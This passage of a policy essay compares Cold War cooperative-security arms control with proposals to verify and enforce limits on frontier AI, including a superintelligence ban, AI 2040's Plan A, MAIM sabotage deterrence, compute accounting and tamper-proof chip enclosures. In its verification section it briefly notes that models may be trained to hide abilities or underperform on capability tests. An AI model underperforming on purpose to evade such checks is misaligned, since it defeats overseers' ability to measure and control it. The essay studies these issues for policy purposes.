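| Limits | Numbers, location and movement of weapons | Training compute, unmonitored chips, research |
| Verification | Data exchange, inspections by mixed-nationality teams | Chip tracking, on-site inspectors, interviews, national intelligence |
| Trade | Disclosure in place of denial | Tracking among members, denial to outsiders |
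| Enforcement | Sanctions, then a multinational force | Sanctions, then disruption of AI projects |
| Authority | A growing web of agreements | One agreement under a US–China council |

A ban on superintelligence is simpler than limits on conventional forces in one respect, because it sets the same limit of zero for everyone. Steinbruner could find no density of tanks that would suit both Israel and its neighbours. Limits on research are much harder, because inspectors would have to establish what thousands of scientists were working on, while inspectors under the CFE treaty only counted objects in depots. The AI version also favours denying exports, which the Carnegie group regarded in 1992 as a failing approach that others would get around. MIRI can reply that advanced chips come from far fewer factories than weapons do.

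The Chayeses' warning about states that feel "threatened and victimized" could apply to the two-member council. Scher and colleagues argue that the council reflects where power lies and makes the agreement quick to amend. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They propose reaching the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which is close to the gradual build-up that Carter, Perry and Steinbruner had in mind.

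### A coalition against a common threat

MIRI prefers to describe the agreement as a defensive coalition, the kind of alliance that rivals form to defeat an urgent threat. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with Stalin in 1941. MIRI expects some companies and governments to find the promise of superintelligence too attractive for threats to deter them, so the coalition would have to make building it impossible. MIRI considers nonproliferation an incomplete model because Nunn-Lugar helped keep existing weapons away from terrorists, while MIRI wants to stop the superpowers themselves from creating something new. Kokotajlo also draws on the Second World War, imagining hundreds of Chinese and American officials in constant contact, as Allied staffs were, instead of two delegations that sign a treaty and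 go home.

This frame explains better than cooperative security why rivals would accept a large sacrifice, but it explains less well how they would police each other. The United States tried to keep the Manhattan Project secret from its Soviet ally, and Soviet agents spied on the project. MIRI's agreement needs foreign inspectors inside data centres for years, and the CFE treaty is a closer precedent for that. A coalition also needs an enemy that its members recognise. MIRI concedes that critics could reasonably doubt whether the AI threat is clear, external or possible to defeat, but expects the threat to become clearer with time.

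### Slower development in the open

Plan A, the policy in *AI 2040*, takes almost the opposite approach to research. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, released the scenario in July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030, according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026). They recommend the plan and give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

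AI companies would publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, but customers' conversations would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the other countries check that it was doing so. Development would continue, with a pause in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts. Companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders. In *Introducing Plan A*, chipmakers would sell only to licensed customers, overseen by auditors from both countries. This resembles the Carnegie group's proposal to track weapons components from source to final use. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of AI computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and the checking hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new centre.

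The blog post *total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal at the most basic level. Because countries would keep building data centres under the plan, a race after the deal collapsed could start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which data centres built under the deal would be destroyed if it broke down. To keep them vulnerable, the plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that valuable and exposed sites invite seizure or a first strike during a false alarm. This would have worried Steinbruner, who wanted nuclear weapons taken off alert to reduce the same kind of danger. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, finds that the plan covers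 monitoring and destruction in detail but barely addresses how the two governments would make decisions together.

*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes limits on both the development and the deployment of frontier AI, designed to allow verification, reporting and independent audits. MIRI focuses on limiting training and research, and mostly does not restrict the use of existing models. If a dangerous model has already been trained, limits on deployment are the ones that matter.

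### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed to much less than any of this. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science official Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight. The two countries had held the opposite positions two years earlier, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

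Trump and Xi met in Washington a year later. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November 2026, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Using the same term does not mean that they share the same fear. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control. Such a channel can help contain an accident, but it does not limit AI capabilities or give inspectors anything to check.

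The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. But Wu reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement about it gave few details.

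## Whether AI limits could be verified and would replace deterrence

Unlike an incident channel, limits on AI would need inspectors, and AI is harder to classify and count than tanks or warheads.

### One model, many uses

The 1992 scheme dealt with tanks, which can both defend and invade, by limiting their number, location and movement. That approach does not work for AI, because the same model can help a chemist design a drug, help a hospital find a security flaw in its network, and help an attacker exploit that flaw. Counting the chips the model runs on would not show how it was being used.

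In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and are so intertwined that an inspector who checks one sees the other. They argue that an inspector who examines a general-purpose AI model might learn a great deal about both a country's economy and its weapons, whereas one who visits a nuclear reactor learns little about the country's army.

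One reply is that a limit does not have to distinguish good uses from bad ones. MIRI's proposed ceiling on training compute would apply equally to a model built for medicine and one built for war. This makes sense if the danger is losing control of a very capable system, whatever its purpose. But the ceiling would also deny medicine the larger models, and it would not restrict military uses of models that already exist.

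Governments can also make military and civilian uses of a technology easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe point out that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could distinguish them. Military AI could likewise run on separate networks and distinctive hardware. But copying a civilian model onto a military computer is much easier than hiding a missile silo. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that might help by letting a model run only on approved chips, such as those in known civilian data centres.

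### What inspectors could infer

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) says that writers on AI often draw on two kinds of nuclear inspection without distinguishing them. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Arms control inspections let rivals judge whether the other side is keeping to an agreed limit, which is closer to what the United States and China would need for AI. Under the nuclear treaties, each state checked the other's declared weapons with satellites, radar and on-site inspections. The on-site inspections mostly involved simple measurement, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

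No simple measurement shows what an AI system can do, so inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | The most computing a site could do | What the site did with it |
| Power use | Whether a large site is running, and roughly how hard | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Training records | How much computing each job used | Whether the records are honest and cover every chip |
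| Tests of the model | Some of what it can do | Whether its developer trained it to hide abilities |

Chip counts alone would not be enough to verify compliance. By the estimate in the previous section, 16 H100s would need two to four years to reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, a data centre with 10,000 of them would need one to two and a half days. A site that served customers the rest of the year could therefore exceed the ceiling in a weekend, so inspectors would want records of individual jobs. Tests come closest to measuring capability itself, but Petrie and colleagues say that making them reliable when a developer wants the model to underperform is a very difficult open problem.

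Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such records might work. Each company would log all its computing by type of job and publish the share that went to making models more capable. In their example, this share falls from 66 to 20 per cent under a slowdown. They argue that the basic version could not withstand determined cheating, but that further auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent.

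Governments would still have to decide how much doubt they could accept. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also offered a chance to spy. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about tolerable risk and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

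An AI agreement could likewise cover giant training runs but leave out research, because only the training runs are visible. Opponents could also exploit the remaining doubt. Opponents of a nuclear test ban argued that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The technique was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side emphasised the assumptions that suited it.

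Daley therefore examines a more modest bargain, in which the two countries would declare and monitor large training runs without capping them. Each side would then have warning of what the other was doing. But a government that expected its lead to give it a lasting monopoly would have little reason to join, and the warning would be useless if it came after someone had trained and copied the model.

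### A ceiling that loses its value

A compute limit weakens as better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing, whereas a tank limit means roughly the same thing ten years later. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would after *t* years achieve what 3ᵗ × 10²⁴ operations achieve today. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the ceiling, so a developer who obeyed the ceiling could match that model about eighteen months after the agreement began (3ᵗ = 5 when *t* = ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.5). If algorithms improved tenfold each year, it would take about eight months.

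Governments could keep pace with better algorithms by dividing the ceiling by three every year. After four years it would be 10²⁴ / 81, or about 1.2 × 10²² operations. The 16 H100s that MIRI would allow outside monitored sites could do that much in nine to eighteen days, so clusters too small for anyone to watch could then exceed the ceiling.

This is the strongest argument for MIRI's restrictions on research. If they slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5-fold a year, matching gpt-oss-120B under the original ceiling would take four years instead of eighteen months. But inspectors would find these restrictions the hardest part of the agreement to check. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without further training by using more compute when it answers. He still defends limits on training compute for the near term, because a large run needs so many chips and so much power, but he treats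 them as a warning indicator that governments would have to keep revising. Compute limits could give governments years to agree on something better, but could not hold capability constant for decades by themselves.

### Companies and their secrets

The governments that signed the nuclear treaties owned the missiles and could order their bases to admit inspectors. But private companies build frontier AI, and *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that these companies can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. National law would have to bind them and the cloud providers that rent out chips. The companies may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification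 is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, though supporting such tools is a much smaller step than admitting Chinese inspectors.

An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one state can expose the other's weaknesses. He thinks AI could make this problem worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads its rival to demand more access. Better analysis would help inspectors catch more cheating, but also extract more secrets from the same data.

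The best technical reply is to build a narrow check into the hardware. Petrie and colleagues would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The processor could certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of computing to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign these certifications. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but early ones might have to compromise on security, and chips already in use have no such enclosure. Daley notes that researchers have shown how to measure and reduce information leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Their methods are unproven against a hostile government.

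Shih and colleagues sort the available verification methods into oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure, and find that some are more mature than others. Current technology is probably good enough to verify an agreement to declare large data centres and training runs. Verifying a strict limit for decades would require tools that nobody has built. Panda observes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, even when technology was also a constraint.

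### Sabotage instead of inspection

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an arrangement that could begin without a treaty. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project before it was finished. The state would start with spying and covert interference, move to open cyberattacks if those failed, and bomb data centres only as a late resort. Each government would expect this response and so would not make the bid.

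Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so the state could not simply wait. Large data centres are hard to protect, and burying them would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because they expect states to break any treaty not backed by "the threat of force". In their terms, MAIM constrains what the great powers intend, whereas the 1992 definition of cooperative security concerned what they are able to do.

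Deterrence requires knowing when to act, which is difficult. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also miss a real rush that depended on a new algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed less infrastructure than they expected.

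Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if rivals rarely come close to superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in a given year that a rival is close. Spies would notice 90 per cent of the time if it were, and would raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The chance of a correct alarm would be 4.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.9) and of a false one 9.5 per cent (0.95 × 0.1), so about two alarms in three would be wrong. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, more than four alarms in five would be right.

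These invented numbers support one part of the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's proposals for inspection and communication would reduce the danger. They say sabotage should be triggered when AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement, and that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also think states will not rush to accept inspection without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage is one, so deterrence could grow into an agreement that the parties can enforce.

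Fear of sabotage also gives a state a reason to refuse inspection, since the details that show a data centre is harmless could help an attacker disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to avoid this with AI inspectors that would report only whether a site complied, an idea they describe as speculative. Until such inspectors work, the threat of sabotage could push a government towards openness or secrecy, and nobody has tried making such a threat.

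RAND researchers have been more critical. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack and neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is preemptive but deny that it has to work the way nuclear deterrence did. Their reply answers the objection to the analogy, but MAIM would still create pressure to attack early on uncertain evidence, which was Steinbruner's worry about preemption.

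Mazarr's alternative is for countries to pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes, along with better intelligence, continued investment and defences against AI-enabled harm. It depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly and in many small steps. If one country pulled ahead suddenly, the pledges would come under the same strain as MAIM.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks MAIM into a chain of three claims. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent. Even then, he argues, the standoff would last only if each side could verify that the other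 was not secretly breaking out.

Algorithmic progress is a problem for MAIM as well as for treaties. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that sabotage would slow AI but not stop it permanently, because developers would eventually no longer need the huge data centres that make good targets. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rule out deterrence, since an unrestrained race could be just as likely to end in nuclear war. But they consider international cooperation essential, and think it needs both verification and strong enforcement.

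### Whether an agreement needs a threat

An agreement with no consequences for cheating would probably fail, but the consequence does not have to be an attack. After New START inspections stopped during the pandemic, the United States could not make Russia resume them, yet it later found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits. One likely reason is that the United States could have expanded its own arsenal in response. In the previous section's payoff example, the prospect of a return to racing was also enough to deter cheating, as long as the cheating was discovered early.

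AI might leave much less time to respond. A state that expected a few months of secret work to give it a decisive lead would not be deterred by the prospect of a race, because it would expect to have won already. Daley suggests consequences that could begin quickly, such as tighter inspections or the loss of market access. The throttling threat that Salib proposes in an article with Simon Goldstein could be used both before and after a deal. Those measures might deter a government that was only tempted to cheat. If a government were willing to risk everything, other states would probably fall back on sabotage, whether or not the agreement mentioned it.

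Cooperative security therefore could not replace deterrence entirely, and the 1992 scheme, which included a multinational force, was not meant to. But it could change what governments rely on from day to day. Under an agreement with inspections, they would have evidence that they need not attack and would use force only as a last resort, whereas under MAIM they look for signs that they should attack.

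### Restraint by one country

A single government can begin to reassure its rivals without their consent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy or subjugate them, which the paper calls "trampling". This assurance is narrower than a limit on AI, because the United States could keep developing AI.

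Promises not to trample other countries are hard to believe. A country with a lot to lose from breaking a pledge today might have almost nothing to lose once AI had made it dominant, so an aggressive government could promise restraint and wait. Leaders are also replaced, and those who stay may change as they gain power. Patell and Guest look at steps that would make trampling difficult or impossible, as well as steps that would give a country more to lose by doing it. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave. Delaney raises a similar idea but doubts that the US government would restrict itself that much.

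Reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure what AI will bring. Suppose a rival government thinks a preventive war would be one-fifth as bad as being trampled by America and would certainly prevent it. If the rival is sure that America will gain a decisive advantage, it will hold back only if it puts the chance of being trampled below 20 per cent. Now suppose it sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50 per cent chance that America would get it. The chance of American dominance is then 25 per cent, and the rival will hold back as long as it thinks a dominant America would be less than 80 per cent likely to trample it. Modest signals might then be enough to reassure it.

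Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments give more weight to actions than to words. A country that pledged restraint while developing AI as fast as it could would reassure few people. Unilateral steps are most useful if others can check and reciprocate them, for example when a country declares a large data centre and invites a rival to do the same.

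### The case against using arms control at all

The pieces in that collection broadly agree that traditional arms control suits AI poorly. NIPP, an American think tank, goes further. It calls counting and capping AI like a class of weapons a category error because, in its view, countries are competing over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. But computing power and chip factories can be counted, and MIRI's proposed limits start with them.

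Vaynman and Volpe would give up on controlling AI itself and instead create an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies would join to keep access to lucrative markets and government resources. The cartel somewhat resembles the web of separate restraints that Carter, Perry and Steinbruner wanted to expand, and it might make drones and missiles easier to limit later, but it would not stop anyone from training a superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that the major powers will reach each milestone at about the same time, so none gains a decisive lead. If they are wrong, their proposal is much less adequate.
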